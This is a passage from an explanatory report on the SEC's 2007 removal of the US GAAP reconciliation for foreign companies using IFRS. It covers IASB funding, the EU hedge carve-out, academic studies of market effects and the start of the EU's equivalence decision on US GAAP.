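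In 2006 the trustees agreed that a better funding system needed many contributors, enough pressure to make free riding difficult, no conditions on the money, and a share for each major economy based on its GDP. By late 2007 Australia, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom had replaced voluntary contributions with a levy or a national payment. This encouraged the SEC, which reasoned that supporting the trustees' efforts would do more for the IASB's independence than requiring foreign companies to produce a reconciliation.

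This is fair, since a reconciliation brings the IASB no money. But the SEC was giving up some bargaining power, because European governments wanted the reconciliation gone and the SEC could have asked for permanent IASB funding first.

### Convergence without a finishing line

The FASB and the IASB had agreed in 2002, and again in 2006, to work towards common standards, a programme known as convergence. The SEC decided that the strength of this process over time mattered more than any particular degree of agreement, so it did not wait for the remaining differences to fall below a set limit.

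One reason lies in where the differences came from. The SEC described three sources, and a mining company could have all of them in one reconciliation:

- an old merger that the company recorded differently under each standard, before the rules on mergers grew closer;
- a choice that both standards allow, such as how to account for a hedge, where the company chose differently under each;
- a rule that still differs, such as whether a company may reverse an earlier write-down of a mine.

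Convergence could remove only the differences caused by the rules. The old merger would still affect the figures for years, and the company could keep making different choices. If the SEC had waited for every reconciling item to disappear, it might never have dropped the reconciliation requirement.

The gaps in IFRS were a more serious worry. IFRS 4, the insurance standard of the time, generally let insurers keep their home country's methods, and IFRS 6 gave mining and oil companies similar freedom over exploration costs. Suppose two gold miners each earn $100 million before exploration costs and spend $12 million on exploratory drilling. If one deducts the $12 million and the other records it as an asset, they report profits of $88 million and $100 million, and both comply with IFRS. A reconciliation to US GAAP would have shown $88 million for both, but without one an analyst has to find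 the difference in the notes.

Some insurance groups asked the SEC to exclude insurers from the rule or to demand extra disclosure from them, but the SEC refused both requests. It expected companies to explain the accounting policies they had chosen and how those policies affected their accounts, and it noted that the IASB was working on standards for both insurance and mining. The IASB has since replaced IFRS 4 with a full insurance standard, but IFRS 6 still lets mining companies choose their policies. For those companies, the SEC accepted an explanation in place of a calculated figure, which helps only if the company explains its policies well.

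### Could investors read the accounts?

Professional users of accounts disagreed about how useful the reconciliation was. Goldman Sachs, Merrill Lynch and the Corporate Reporting Users' Forum, a group of investors and analysts, told the SEC that it did little to help them evaluate IFRS accounts. The drug company Novartis and the phone maker Nokia said analysts rarely asked about theirs. But the hedge fund Maverick Capital and the research firm R.G. Associates used the figures, and pointed to items they would not have known about from the IFRS accounts alone.

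The SEC acknowledged that some investors would need training. It argued that they would need to learn only one set of international standards, and that few companies were affected compared with the size of the American market. It also pointed out that a reconciliation had never been a full set of US GAAP accounts, so investors in foreign companies already had to work with unfamiliar accounts.

To find out how well companies applied IFRS, the SEC's staff reviewed the annual reports of more than 100 foreign private issuers and published their observations. Critics cited these observations as proof that companies were applying the standards inconsistently. The staff had found problems, but said these problems did not seem more widespread or serious than those in US GAAP accounts.

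That is the right comparison, because no accounting standard is free of errors. But all the companies reviewed were still preparing reconciliations, and that work may have kept their IFRS accounts in better order. Reviewing more files would not have removed this limitation. The SEC recognised that some companies might have chosen the IFRS option closest to US GAAP only to avoid reporting a difference. Once the reconciliation ended, they would no longer have that reason, and their accounts could differ more from American ones.

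### What a company has to do

The SEC lets a foreign private issuer omit the reconciliation if it meets these conditions:

- its accounts comply with IFRS as issued by the IASB, whose authoritative text is in English;
- it states this "unreservedly and explicitly" in a note to the accounts;
- its independent auditor gives an opinion that the accounts comply with the IASB's text, with no qualification on that point.

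A company that fails any of these conditions must reconcile to US GAAP as before. Most countries that use IFRS bring it into their own law, sometimes with changes, so accounts described as IFRS at home might not follow the IASB's text. The Australian gold miner from the last section can still prepare its accounts under Australian standards. If those standards produce the same result as the IASB's text, the company can state that it complies with both, and its auditor can give an opinion on both.

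Europe's securities regulators thought the extra audit opinion was unnecessary. An auditor who found a departure from IFRS would have to qualify the ordinary opinion anyway, because the company had claimed full compliance. The SEC kept the requirement, so the auditor must check the accounts directly against the IASB's text.

The MJDS's main forms have a size test, but the SEC set none for IFRS accounts and did not phase the change in. It thought such limits would weaken the incentive to adopt IFRS. Several commentators added that the reconciliation was most burdensome for small companies.

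The SEC also rejected some more generous proposals. One would have let a company keep its national standards and reconcile its accounts to IFRS instead of US GAAP, but the SEC wanted such companies to switch to IFRS.

Auditors still had to follow American auditing standards, SEC staff still reviewed the accounts, and oil and gas companies still had to supply the extra information required by an American standard. The SEC kept the oil and gas requirement because most commentators on that question found the information useful, but it added no comparable requirement for mining exploration or insurance.

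Using IFRS could also affect a company's liability. American law gives companies some protection if a forecast turns out wrong, but not if the forecast is in the financial statements. IFRS requires forward-looking information on market risk in the notes to those statements, where it is unprotected, although disclosure on the same subject elsewhere in Form 20-F is protected. Commentators asked the SEC to fix this. The SEC answered that the problem existed with or without a reconciliation, and postponed dealing with it.

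### The European exception for hedges

The condition about the IASB's own text caused an immediate problem in Europe, because the EU had left part of IAS 39, the standard on financial instruments, out of its law. People called this omission the "carve-out".

The EU's change to IAS 39 concerned how banks account for hedges. Suppose a bank signs a contract to protect itself against a change in interest rates. Rates move, the contract loses $10 million, and the position it protects gains $10 million. The accounts show the contract at market value but may not show the offsetting gain, so the bank reports a $10 million loss although it is no worse off. Hedge accounting lets the bank record the gain and the loss together. IAS 39 restricted this treatment, and the EU dropped some of the restrictions, which made hedge accounting easier to use for customer deposits.

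Few companies used the carve-out. Deutsche Bank, HSBC and Lloyds told the SEC that they did not, and the European Commission wrote that the carve-out made no practical difference to the vast majority of EU companies listed in the United States. Many commentators therefore asked the SEC to accept the EU's version of IFRS as it stood.

The SEC would not exempt companies that used the EU's carve-out from IFRS from reconciling their accounts to US GAAP. It did give temporary relief to EU companies that had already used the carve-out in their SEC filings, because they had done so before they could know it would put them at a disadvantage. For their first two financial years ending after 15 November 2007, these companies could reconcile to the IASB's version of IFRS instead of US GAAP. For a bank with a December year-end, that covered the 2007 and 2008 accounts. From 2009 it had to give up the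 carve-out or resume full reconciliation to US GAAP.

Hardly anyone used the rule, and the larger worry was what the EU might do next. European companies told the SEC that if the EU endorsed a new standard late, or rejected one, they might be unable to comply with both versions. If the SEC had accepted the EU's text, it would have accepted those future changes too, and other countries could have asked for the same treatment. Its refusal gave European companies listed in New York a reason to oppose further carve-outs at home.

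### What the SEC expected companies to save

The SEC estimated that foreign companies filed 942 annual reports on Form 20-F each year and that the rule would affect about 140 of them. It assumed that leaving out the reconciliation would cut the work on each by 5 per cent, or 132 hours out of 2,631. The company's own staff would have worked a quarter of those hours, and outside professionals charging $400 an hour would have worked the rest.

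| | Each company | All 140 companies |
|---|---|---|
| Hours saved | 132 | 18,480 |
| In-house hours (25%) | 33 | 4,620 |
| Outside hours (75%) | 99 | 13,860 |
| Outside fees saved at $400 an hour | $39,600 | $5,544,000 |

The SEC did not estimate the cost of the in-house hours. Two companies that prepared reconciliations, the drinks group Diageo and the agricultural company Syngenta, thought the estimate too low. The SEC replied that the time varied greatly between companies and did not change the percentage. The figures also exclude any cost of delay, although companies had complained in 1999 that the reconciliation delayed their accounts.

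Even several times $39,600 would matter little to a company the size of Diageo. The SEC expected a larger benefit from a network effect, in which each company that adopts IFRS gives investors more reason to learn the standards, which in turn gives other companies more reason to adopt them. It expected the number of eligible companies to grow quickly because about 500 Canadian and 80 Israeli companies filed accounts with it, and both countries had announced a move to IFRS.

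### The critics' case

The CFA Institute and several other critics favored a single global standard but thought the SEC was acting too soon. They pointed partly to the reconciliations, many of which still showed large differences in net income, as evidence that convergence was far from complete. They also feared that dropping the reconciliation requirement would slow or stop convergence, since companies would no longer have to pay to reconcile the remaining differences.

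The SEC answered that markets would supply the incentive. Investors wanted comparable figures whatever the SEC required, and the two boards were already writing new standards together on subjects where both thought their existing rules needed improvement. Many commentators agreed, but the SEC was predicting what two private boards would do over many years, with little evidence beyond the boards' stated commitment.

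The CFA Institute objected more specifically to the timing. The IASB had promised not to make any major new standard compulsory before 2009, so that companies new to IFRS could adjust. The institute wanted the SEC to wait until this pause ended, because the pause would delay improvements for investors. The SEC pointed out that the IASB was still issuing standards and that companies could generally adopt them early. This only partly answers the complaint, since the companies with the weakest accounts are unlikely to adopt new standards early.

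Critics also valued the reconciliation as a check, because an auditor who has to explain every difference between two profit figures may notice a mistake in one of them. The CFA Institute doubted that auditors had enough IFRS training to manage without it. The accounting firms said that auditors did, and the firms were the best informed on this, though they also had an interest in saying so. They added that they would build up their expertise faster once the reconciliation was gone.

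The CFA Institute objected that nobody enforced IFRS worldwide. National regulators might interpret the same standard differently, and IFRS could gradually split into several versions. To prevent this, the SEC relied on cooperation with other regulators. IOSCO had set up a database in which regulators shared their decisions on IFRS, and the SEC and its European counterparts had agreed to consult each other before reaching conflicting conclusions. Neither arrangement could force a regulator to change its position. But the SEC kept the power to question any accounts filed with it, so the lack of a global enforcer was less of a risk to American investors than to others.

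### What became of convergence

In August 2007 the SEC also asked whether American companies should be allowed to use IFRS. Foreign companies would soon be able to choose between IFRS and US GAAP, a choice American companies did not have. Mondaq reported strong support at the SEC's public sessions, though the SEC had not yet scheduled a rule.

In November 2008 the SEC proposed a second roadmap. It would have let some large American companies use IFRS almost at once, and the SEC would have decided in 2011 whether to require IFRS for all American public companies from 2014. By then the financial crisis had changed the SEC's priorities. Its staff studied the question for two years and published a final report in July 2012 that made no recommendation. They had found little support for adopting the IASB's standards outright and were concerned about the IFRS Foundation's funding, among other things.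 The SEC never decided whether to require IFRS, and American public companies still use US GAAP.

Convergence lasted somewhat longer. The SEC had named revenue, leases and the layout of financial statements as part of the boards' joint programme. In 2014 the boards issued nearly identical standards on revenue. Their 2016 lease standards both put most leases on the balance sheet but often spread the yearly cost differently. They never finished the joint project on layout. Their rules on bad loans ended up differing more. An American bank records the losses it expects over a loan's life as soon as it lends, while a bank using IFRS generally starts with losses from defaults possible in the next twelve months.

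As the SEC had expected, the boards kept working together without the reconciliation, at least for several years, but the critics were right that they would not finish. It is hard to say whether the 2007 rule made any difference, because the boards had real disagreements about leases and loans, and both had less reason to compromise once the United States had stopped moving towards IFRS. The SEC continued to accept IFRS accounts after the process it had called important wound down.

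### The warning of 2025

Paul Atkins, who had voted for the 2007 rule as a commissioner and became the SEC's chairman in 2025, raised the question of funding again at an OECD meeting in Paris on 10 September 2025. Thomson Reuters reported him as saying that if the IASB did not get "full, stable funding", one of the premises of the 2007 decision might no longer hold, and the SEC might need to review that decision.

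Atkins was targeting the International Sustainability Standards Board (ISSB), a second board that the IFRS Foundation created in 2021 to write standards on subjects such as climate risk. The same trustees raise money for both boards. Romanek's *SEC Chair Atkins Urges IFRS Foundation to Forego ISSB Support* includes an extract from the speech in which Atkins urged the foundation to put the IASB first and cautioned against using accounting standards as a "backdoor" for political or social aims. Dan Goelzer, a former SEC general counsel, told Treasury Today that he saw the speech as a warning from an SEC with no sympathy for climate disclosure.

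Bloomberg Law's *SEC Chair Threatens Global Companies' Accounting Flexibility* reported Atkins as saying that the 2007 relief had been contingent on reliable funding. The SEC did consider funding when it adopted the rule, but it went ahead before the trustees had solved the problem, and none of the conditions a company must meet concerns funding. Shell and Rio Tinto, which Bloomberg Law gives as examples of companies using the relief, would not lose it automatically if the IASB ran short of money. The SEC would first have to propose a new rule and take comments. A new rule could also affect Canadian companies, because the MJDS forms refer to the same provisions of Form 20-F.

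The SEC's own argument from 2007 also counts against bringing back the reconciliation over the IASB's funding. Companies would pay for the extra work, but the IASB would receive no more money. Threatening to bring it back may be more useful than doing so, because governments and companies that want to keep the exemption would have a reason to contribute.

The foundation replied on the day of the speech that it was halfway through a two-year programme to plan its long-term funding and become more efficient. It keeps the two boards' money separate, so a country can pay only for the board whose standards it uses. According to IFRS Foundation slides, the IASB's contributed income is £23.17 million and its earned income, from sources such as licences and subscriptions, is £14.39 million, so contributions still supply more than 60 per cent of its money.

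The SEC continued to press the IFRS Foundation. Bloomberg Law's *SEC Chief Accountant Stresses Global Collaboration on Standards* (2025) reported that in December 2025 the SEC's chief accountant, Kurt Hohl, said he wanted as much "cooperation and convergence" on standards as possible because it reduces confusion among investors. The consultancy Alvarez & Marsal (2026) reported that Hohl was also concerned about how much money was going to the ISSB compared with the IASB, and that the SEC was monitoring the foundation's governance and funding.

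In August 2026 the IFRS Foundation's trustees approved a five-year plan to ask every country that uses the accounting standards to contribute, seek money from market participants who benefit from them, and earn more from licensing (IFRS Foundation, 2026). Until these measures work, the IASB may draw on its reserves. The trustees also expect to cut each board to ten members from 2028. The Foundation's consultation on its constitution links this change to keeping the boards within their available resources (IFRS Foundation, 2026).

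It is doubtful whether this amounts to "full, stable funding". Atkins objected to the ISSB's claim on the money, yet the ISSB has a path to funding through 2031, while the IASB has a plan and its savings. But the IASB is not close to closing, and a wider base of contributors is what the SEC asked for in 2007.

The SEC does not appear to have begun the review. Mondaq's summary of its 2026 agenda does not mention the reconciliation.

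## Did investors lose anything when the reconciliation ended?

Accounting academics disagreed about the SEC's 2007 decision. One committee of the American Accounting Association supported it because IFRS accounts seemed similar in quality to American ones. Another called it "premature" because the reconciliations still showed large differences and share prices seemed to reflect them. Yohn (2007), who helped write the second committee's letter, told the Senate banking committee that American investors would have significantly less relevant information.

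Researchers have since tested that prediction several times. Most found little or no damage to trading in the companies' shares, but some found that investors lost something. The financial crisis was spreading as the rule took effect, which makes most of these results harder to interpret.

### How far apart the figures were

*The European-U.S. "GAAP Gap"* (Henry, Lin and Yang, 2009) studied the reconciliations of 75 EU companies listed in the United States, covering 2004 to 2006. The average gaps in profit and equity shrank over the three years but remained significant. Most of the difference came from pensions and goodwill, which is what a buyer pays for a company beyond the value of its identifiable assets. According to the Journal of Accountancy, more than 70 per cent of the companies had a higher return on equity under IFRS than under US GAAP.

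Kim, Li and Li (2012), *Does Eliminating the Form 20-F Reconciliation ... Have Capital Market Consequences?*, is the most detailed study of the rule change and reports the gaps between IFRS and US GAAP figures in 2006. Among the IFRS companies in its sample, profit under the two standards differed by an average of 3.5 per cent of shareholders' equity, and equity itself differed by 38 per cent. On average, profit was higher and equity lower under IFRS.

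These gaps matter to anyone comparing companies. If a European drinks company had equity of $1,000 million and a profit of $150 million under IFRS, its return would be 15 per cent. Applying the study's average gaps, its US GAAP profit would be $124 million and its equity $1,267 million, a return of just under 10 per cent. An investor who compared the IFRS return with an American rival's would overrate the European company by about five percentage points. A few extreme companies may have pulled the averages up, but the gaps were not trivial.

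Companies still using their own national standards had a much larger average profit gap, 8 per cent of equity, although their equity gap was similar. This somewhat supports the SEC's decision to keep the reconciliation for them.

### Did investors use the reconciliation?

One test is whether reconciliations help to explain share prices beyond what the IFRS figures already explain. In a review of earlier work, Kim, Li and Li report that Harris and Muller (1999) found that they did, for 31 companies between 1992 and 1996, although the result depended on the statistical model. Henry, Lin and Yang found something similar, and their result also depended on the model. Gordon, Jorgensen and Linthicum (2010), in *Could IFRS Replace US GAAP?*, studied every company that filed a reconciliation from IFRS for 2004 to 2006. They found that profits under the two standards had many characteristics in common,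 but that the reconciliation still added information.

None of this proves that investors read the schedule. A bad acquisition can lower both the share price and the US GAAP profit, even if investors learned about the acquisition from the newspapers.

Trading volume is more direct evidence, because people who learn something new from a document often trade on it. Chen and Sami (2008) studied 48 IFRS companies between 1995 and 2004 and found more unusual trading around the reconciliation's release when the profit gap was larger. When they repeated the test for 2005 and 2006, the reaction came mainly from companies using IFRS for the first time. Two other teams, using data from 2002 to 2006 and from 2005 to 2006, found no unusual trading.

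These results would be consistent if investors needed the reconciliation while a company was new to IFRS and relied on it less later. The reconciliation also arrived late, because companies had six months after the end of the financial year to file Form 20-F, and by then they had usually announced their results at home.

Senteney, Gao and Bazaz, in *Impact of ADR Forms 20-F reconciliation on trading volume*, also found no abnormal returns or abnormal trading volume for companies that had originally used IFRS. They concluded that American investors regard IFRS as equal in quality to US GAAP. That goes too far, because investors may ignore a late document whatever they think of IFRS.

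### Comparing the changes

Comparing 2007 with 2008 to find the effect of ending the reconciliation would be misleading, because so much else affected share prices in those years. Kim, Li and Li therefore compared 78 foreign companies using IFRS with 162 foreign companies that the change did not affect, of which 95 used US GAAP and 67 used national standards.

Their method is easiest to see with the bid-ask spread. If a dealer will buy a share at $9.90 and sell it at $10.10, the spread is 2 per cent of the midpoint. Dealers widen the spread when they fear that the other party to a trade knows more than they do. If only some investors could do without the reconciliation, spreads should have widened after it ended.

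The IFRS companies' average spread widened from 2.6 to 3.1 per cent, while the other companies' average spread widened from 2.7 to 5.5 per cent over the same period. The researchers subtracted the second change from the first, a method called difference-in-differences, and found that the IFRS companies' spreads had widened by 2.2 percentage points less than the comparison group's. The subtraction isolates the effect of the rule only if both groups' spreads would have changed by the same amount without it.

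The table gives their main unadjusted results. The trading measures mostly cover the 90 days after each company filed its Form 20-F. "Before" is the last financial year with a reconciliation, and "after" is the first year without one. The differences are calculated from unrounded figures.

| Measure | IFRS companies, before → after | Other foreign companies, before → after | Difference between the changes | p-value |
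|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bid-ask spread, % of share price | 2.6 → 3.1 | 2.7 → 5.5 | −2.2 | 0.22 |
| Days on which the share price did not move, % | 0.9 → 1.3 | 1.4 → 2.3 | −0.5 | 0.40 |
| Estimated share of trades by better-informed investors, % | 11.9 → 10.7 | 15.8 → 14.8 | −0.3 | 0.86 |
| Return that shareholders require (cost of equity), % | 9.6 → 12.6 | 11.0 → 13.7 | +0.2 | 0.90 |
| Analysts' forecast error, % of share price | 1.4 → 3.7 | 1.7 → 3.8 | +0.2 | 0.77 |
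| Spread of analysts' forecasts of earnings per share | 0.233 → 0.400 | 0.155 → 0.229 | +0.094 | 0.28 |
| Shares held by institutions, % | 5.3 → 5.2 | 17.6 → 17.3 | +0.2 | 0.98 |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large by chance if the rule had no effect. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant only if its p-value is below 0.05, and none of these results comes close. For the trading measures, Kim, Li and Li also ran regressions that adjusted for things like company size, share price, industry and country, and again found no significant harm.

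They then split the IFRS companies by the size of their old profit gap. If investors had lost useful information, companies with large gaps should have suffered more, but the two halves did not differ significantly. A few of the separate estimates were significant at the 0.05 level, all in the direction of easier trading.

The cost-of-equity result deserves little weight. The researchers had to infer the cost of equity from share prices and analysts' forecasts, and their estimates performed badly when they checked them against later returns.

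### "No effect found" and "no effect"

A study can find no effect because there is none, or because its measurements are too imprecise to detect one. Kim, Li and Li have null results of both kinds.

After adjustments, the IFRS companies' spreads narrowed by about 4 per cent relative to the other companies'. The published statistics imply a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 9 per cent narrower to 2 per cent wider, so a serious widening is unlikely if the comparison group is a good one. The result for price impact, which is how far a given amount of trading moves the share price, is almost as reassuring, because it is consistent with an increase of at most about 5 per cent.

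Another measure of trading costs, inferred from the pattern of daily returns, is practically useless here because its margin of error runs from a fall of about four-fifths to a roughly tenfold rise. The result for analysts' forecasts is also less reassuring than its p-value makes it look. The spread of forecasts grew by 0.094 more for IFRS companies than for the others, which is 40 per cent of the IFRS companies' starting level. With only 34 IFRS companies in that test, the difference could easily be due to chance, but it could also be real.

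The researchers recognised that the small sample might be a problem, so they calculated the power of their tests, meaning the probability of detecting an effect that exists. Six of their seven main regressions met the usual standard of 80 per cent. They advised caution about this calculation, and a further reason for caution is that it measured the power to detect three things together: the permanent difference between the two groups, the general change from one year to the next, and the effect of the rule. The general change was very large for some measures, so a test could easily meet the standard and still have little chance of detecting the rule's own effect. The margins of error are a better guide to whether the tests could detect that effect.

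### The financial crisis

The rule took effect in March 2008. A company with a December year-end had until the end of June to file its first Form 20-F without a reconciliation, so the 90 days that followed could include the failure of Lehman Brothers in September. The researchers also tried a fixed period from October 2007 to September 2008 and got similar results, but that period also includes Lehman's failure.

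A comparison group removes the effect of a crisis only if the crisis affects both groups equally. But the median IFRS company had assets of $30.9 billion, compared with $4.1 billion in the comparison group, and its share price was less volatile. If spreads widen more at small, volatile companies in a crisis, the comparison overstates how much the IFRS companies' spreads would have widened anyway. That could hide a real loss from the SEC's decision. Adjusting for size does not fully solve this, because it works only if size matters as much in a crisis year as in a calm one.

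Kim, Li and Li partly answered the objection by repeating their tests with American companies of similar size in the same industries, and they got much the same results. But 56 of the 78 IFRS companies were incorporated in the European Union, including 22 in Britain. The crisis may have affected them differently from American companies, which could have biased the results in either direction.

An older German study avoids the problem. In 1999 and 2000, companies on Germany's New Market, a stock exchange segment for young companies, had to choose between international standards and US GAAP. Leuz (2003) found no significant difference between the two groups in spreads, trading volume relative to the number of shares, or how much analysts disagreed. This is indirect evidence, because these investors never lost a reconciliation and the companies chose their own standard, but it makes it more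 plausible that investors can manage with either standard.

### What shareholders expected

Another way to avoid the effects of the financial crisis is to look at how share prices moved when investors learned that the SEC was likely to drop the requirement, since it voted ten months before Lehman failed. *The Impact of Eliminating the Form 20-F Reconciliation on Shareholder Wealth* (Chen and Khurana, 2015) measured returns around the events connected with the decision. Shares in IFRS companies gained more than the general market would explain. Chen and Khurana found no such gain for foreign companies using other standards, for American companies, or for other companies in the IFRS companies' home countries.

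The gains were larger at companies that stood to save more money, and smaller at companies with a large gap between their IFRS and US GAAP figures. Chen and Khurana concluded that shareholders somewhat valued the reconciliation, but that its cost generally outweighed their concern about losing it. They found less evidence of a loss at companies that had used IFRS for longer.

This is probably the best single result on the question, because it can show a loss even when a larger saving outweighs it. The size of the effect is puzzling, though. For a company worth $20 billion, a gain of even 0.1 per cent is $20 million, about 500 times the $39,600 a year that the SEC expected an average company to save in outside fees. Investors may have thought the SEC's estimate far too low, or they may have expected other benefits, such as quicker access to American capital.

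There is evidence that companies saved money. *Eliminating the Form 20-F Reconciliation and Audit Pricing* reports that audit fees fell after the change, though by less at companies whose auditors specialised in their industry. It also draws on earlier research, including Kang, Krishnan, Wolfe and Yi (2012), which found that managers of foreign companies were more inclined to manipulate profits when they had to reconcile them. Critics of the SEC's decision had valued the reconciliation as a check on the accounts, but if this research is right, it may also have given managers a reason to distort them.

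### Evidence of a loss

Chakrabarty and Shaw (2012), in *Eliminating the 20-F reconciliation from IFRS to U.S. GAAP*, studied trading around the dates on which companies filed Form 20-F. Effective spreads, which reflect the prices at which people actually traded, widened more for companies using IFRS than for foreign companies using US GAAP. Among the IFRS companies, spreads widened most for those whose equity had differed most between the two standards. Chakrabarty and Shaw concluded that investors had lost useful information.

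The link with the size of the equity gap is the more persuasive part, because a general panic would not obviously track an old accounting difference. But it could do so indirectly, since goodwill and pensions caused much of the gap, and a company that had made large acquisitions or owed large pensions might also have looked riskier in 2008.

Kim, Li and Li found no such pattern, but they sorted companies by the gap in profit, not equity. The equity gap was about ten times as large, so investors may have felt the loss of the reconciliation mainly when reading the balance sheet. The two studies also cover different periods of trading. Dealers might be wary for only a few days after a company files a document that is hard to interpret, which would barely affect a 90-day figure.

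*Liability of foreignness* (Dugan, Turner and Wheatley, 2018) found that after the reconciliation ended, American institutions reduced the share of their international investments held in EU companies listed in the United States. American mutual funds also became more likely to choose companies from countries with strong investor protection and a high international profile. The researchers argued that accounts without a reconciliation cost more to analyse and that the companies' savings did not offset the extra cost.

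Companies' savings on preparing their accounts do little for a fund that has to spend more time reading them. If investors sell because they can't compare companies, that is a more serious loss than a slightly wider spread. But American investors had many other reasons to sell European shares after 2007, including the banking crisis. Kim, Li and Li found that institutional ownership of IFRS companies hardly changed, but they studied only the first year, and funds may take longer to change their portfolios.

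The most recent evidence of harm concerns pensions. Rafay and Hassan (2026), in *IAS-19 and the Challenges of Comparability*, followed 59 companies from 2004 to 2024. From each company's last reconciliation before 2008, they calculated the gap between its pension liability under IFRS and under US GAAP, as a percentage of total assets. They then examined whether companies with larger gaps had worse results after the reconciliation ended.

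Larger gaps were associated with larger errors in analysts' profit forecasts, more disagreement among analysts, and loan costs that were more sensitive to the gap. The effect was stronger at companies with few analysts and in countries with weak enforcement. The share-price results were less consistent. Rafay and Hassan found negative reactions immediately after the change but small positive average effects over the whole period.

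Following companies for so long helps in studying how investors adapt, but it also gives other causes more time to affect the results. The international pension standard changed during these years, which made reported pension figures more volatile. A gap from 2007 is a poor description of a company's pension accounting in 2020. Large pension plans were also vulnerable to the fall in share prices in 2008, so analysts might have struggled with these companies even with a reconciliation. Rafay and Hassan adjusted for the size of each plan and compared the trends before 2007, which deals with some of these problems but leaves them with few companies and only four early years.

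*The Effects of Relaxing the Reconciliation Requirement in Foreign Private Issuers' SEC Filings*, an article on how the rule affected earnings management, describes the research on costs and benefits as inconclusive. That is a fair description of the evidence on whether anyone lost useful information. Trading in these large companies probably didn't suffer badly, and the evidence on that is clearer.

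### Where investors looked instead

If the reconciliation had some value and its removal did so little damage, investors may have found the information elsewhere. Kim, Pinto and Sul (2025), in *The impact of SEC reporting changes on information acquisition and market dynamics*, found that after the change, investors obtained fewer of the IFRS companies' Forms 20-F when the forms came out long after the companies had announced their results at home. Investors made more use of the earlier announcements on Form 6-K.

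Many foreign companies trade in the United States through American depositary receipts, certificates that represent shares held abroad. After the reconciliation ended, the prices of these receipts reacted more strongly to results announced in the home country, especially where that country had strong institutions. They also moved more closely with the prices of the home shares.

So American investors seem to have relied more on the home market once the SEC stopped requiring the reconciliation. This probably works well for a German company with a large following in Frankfurt, but it would not work for the many Form 20-F companies whose shares trade almost entirely in New York, because investors have no home market to follow.

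Companies might also have replaced the lost information themselves. Kim, Li and Li found that none of their 78 IFRS companies kept publishing a reconciliation voluntarily. Before the change, the companies issued an average of 17 press releases in the 90 days after filing, compared with 15 afterwards. But Yu (2011), in a doctoral dissertation, found that IFRS companies voluntarily disclosed more in their financial reports about the items they had previously reconciled. This was more likely among companies with more American revenue and less likely among those with more American competitors.

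These findings can both be right, because a company can explain its pension accounting in a note without issuing a press release about it. If Yu is right, some companies replaced part of the missing information, and studies that found no harm may have measured the combined effect of removing the reconciliation and adding better notes. That would still support the SEC's decision, but it would be less encouraging for a regulator whose companies have no reason to volunteer anything. Yu reached no firm conclusion on whether the extra disclosure affected trading.

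Investors could also use the old reconciliations. Someone analysing a company's 2007 accounts could look up the 2006 reconciliation and make a reasonable guess at the pension or goodwill adjustment. This would have softened the effect of ending the requirement in the first year, the period that Kim, Li and Li studied most closely. Investors in a company that listed in New York in 2015 had no old reconciliation to consult.

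### Would less expert readers manage as well?

A person who buys shares in Diageo can pay a reasonable price without understanding IFRS, because the price reflects the work of professional investors who read the accounts and trade on what they find. Most of these studies measure the results of that process through spreads, returns or analysts' forecasts. They can show that a market kept working under a different standard even if most individual shareholders couldn't have explained that standard, but none of them tested whether readers understood the accounts.

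Kim, Li and Li came closest to testing the effect on less expert investors. They split their sample by institutional ownership, assuming that institutions are more sophisticated than other shareholders, and found no significant difference between companies with high and low institutional ownership. But this measure is crude for foreign companies. Institutions in their database held only about 5 per cent of the average IFRS company, probably because the data missed many European institutions that held shares at home. Low recorded ownership may therefore be a poor guide to how expert a company's shareholders were.

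Rafay and Hassan's finding about companies with few analysts suggests the opposite, and it makes sense, because a difficult pension note is harder to use if nobody has worked through it first. *Cross-Border Investments in Private Firms*, by Allee, Dinh and Stenzel, gives some further support. It examines a German reform that moved national accounting rules closer to IFRS. Foreign ownership of the affected private companies rose by 2 to 8 per cent compared with unaffected companies.

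Foreign investors in a private company have no market price to rely on, so comparable accounts should matter more to them. The German reform changed the accounts themselves and did not add a reconciliation, so it is not the reverse of what the SEC did. Its investors were also experienced. Still, the reform suggests that a result from large listed companies may not hold where fewer people read the documents.

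The SEC accepted a different accounting standard in 2007 but kept its other safeguards, including audits, staff reviews and liability for false statements. The studies can't show what would happen if a regulator gave those up too.

Familiarity with IFRS also seems to have helped. Chen and Khurana found that the reconciliation mattered less at companies with longer experience of IFRS, and so did Chen and Sami. Professional investors read hundreds of IFRS accounts and had years of reconciliations to learn from. Someone who reads a foreign document once a year, with nothing to restate it in familiar terms, would learn much more slowly.

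## How did the EU decide that US GAAP was equivalent?

Once European companies had to use IFRS, the EU had to decide whether American companies could keep using US GAAP accounts in Europe. In 2008 it decided that they could. The legal test was whether investors would make the same decisions under either standard, but EU officials relied mainly on the standard-setters' promise to converge and on the SEC's recent decision to accept IFRS accounts from European companies.

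### Why the question arose

The Prospectus Directive and the Transparency Directive, which covers annual and half-yearly reports, extended the EU's 2005 IFRS requirement to foreign issuers from January 2007. A foreign issuer could keep using its national accounting standard only if the EU found it equivalent to IFRS.

Without an equivalence decision, an American machinery maker with shares listed in New York and Frankfurt would have had to restate its accounts under IFRS for Germany or leave the Frankfurt market.

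In December 2006, the European Commission, the EU's executive body, postponed ruling on equivalence. Its *Decision 2006/891* let foreign companies keep using American, Canadian or Japanese accounting standards for two more years while the standard-setters worked on the differences.

### A test based on investors' decisions

The European Commission set the test in *Commission Regulation (EC) No 1569/2007* (2007). A foreign standard may count as equivalent if accounts prepared under it let investors make a "similar assessment" of the company's assets, liabilities, financial position, profit and prospects, so that they are "likely to make the same decisions" about buying, keeping or selling its securities.

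Two standards can therefore produce different profits and still be equivalent, as long as investors would make the same decision about the shares. Say the machinery maker's accounts value a factory at $100 million. The company expects the factory to bring in $110 million over its remaining life, but that future money is worth only $80 million today, and no buyer would pay more than that. Under US GAAP, the company leaves the value alone because the expected $110 million is more than $100 million. Under IFRS, it compares the $100 million with the $80 million and deducts the $20 million difference from profit.

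The regulation does not specify how to determine this, which investors to consider, or how large a difference has to be to matter.

### CESR's list of 2005

The Commission took its technical advice from the Committee of European Securities Regulators (CESR), a group of national regulators that the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) later replaced. In June 2004 the Commission asked CESR to compare American, Canadian and Japanese standards with IFRS. CESR had to judge the standards in force on 1 January 2005 and ignore convergence projects.

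In CESR's *Technical Advice on Equivalence of Certain Third Country GAAP* (2005), the committee advised that each country's standards, "taken as a whole", were equivalent to IFRS. But it wanted companies to supply extra information wherever a significant difference affected them:

- "Disclosure A" would explain a transaction and how the company had accounted for it, without recalculating anything under IFRS;
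- "Disclosure B" would give the effect on profit or equity, before and after tax, if the company had followed IFRS;
- a supplementary statement would restate a condensed balance sheet and profit statement for one particular IFRS rule.

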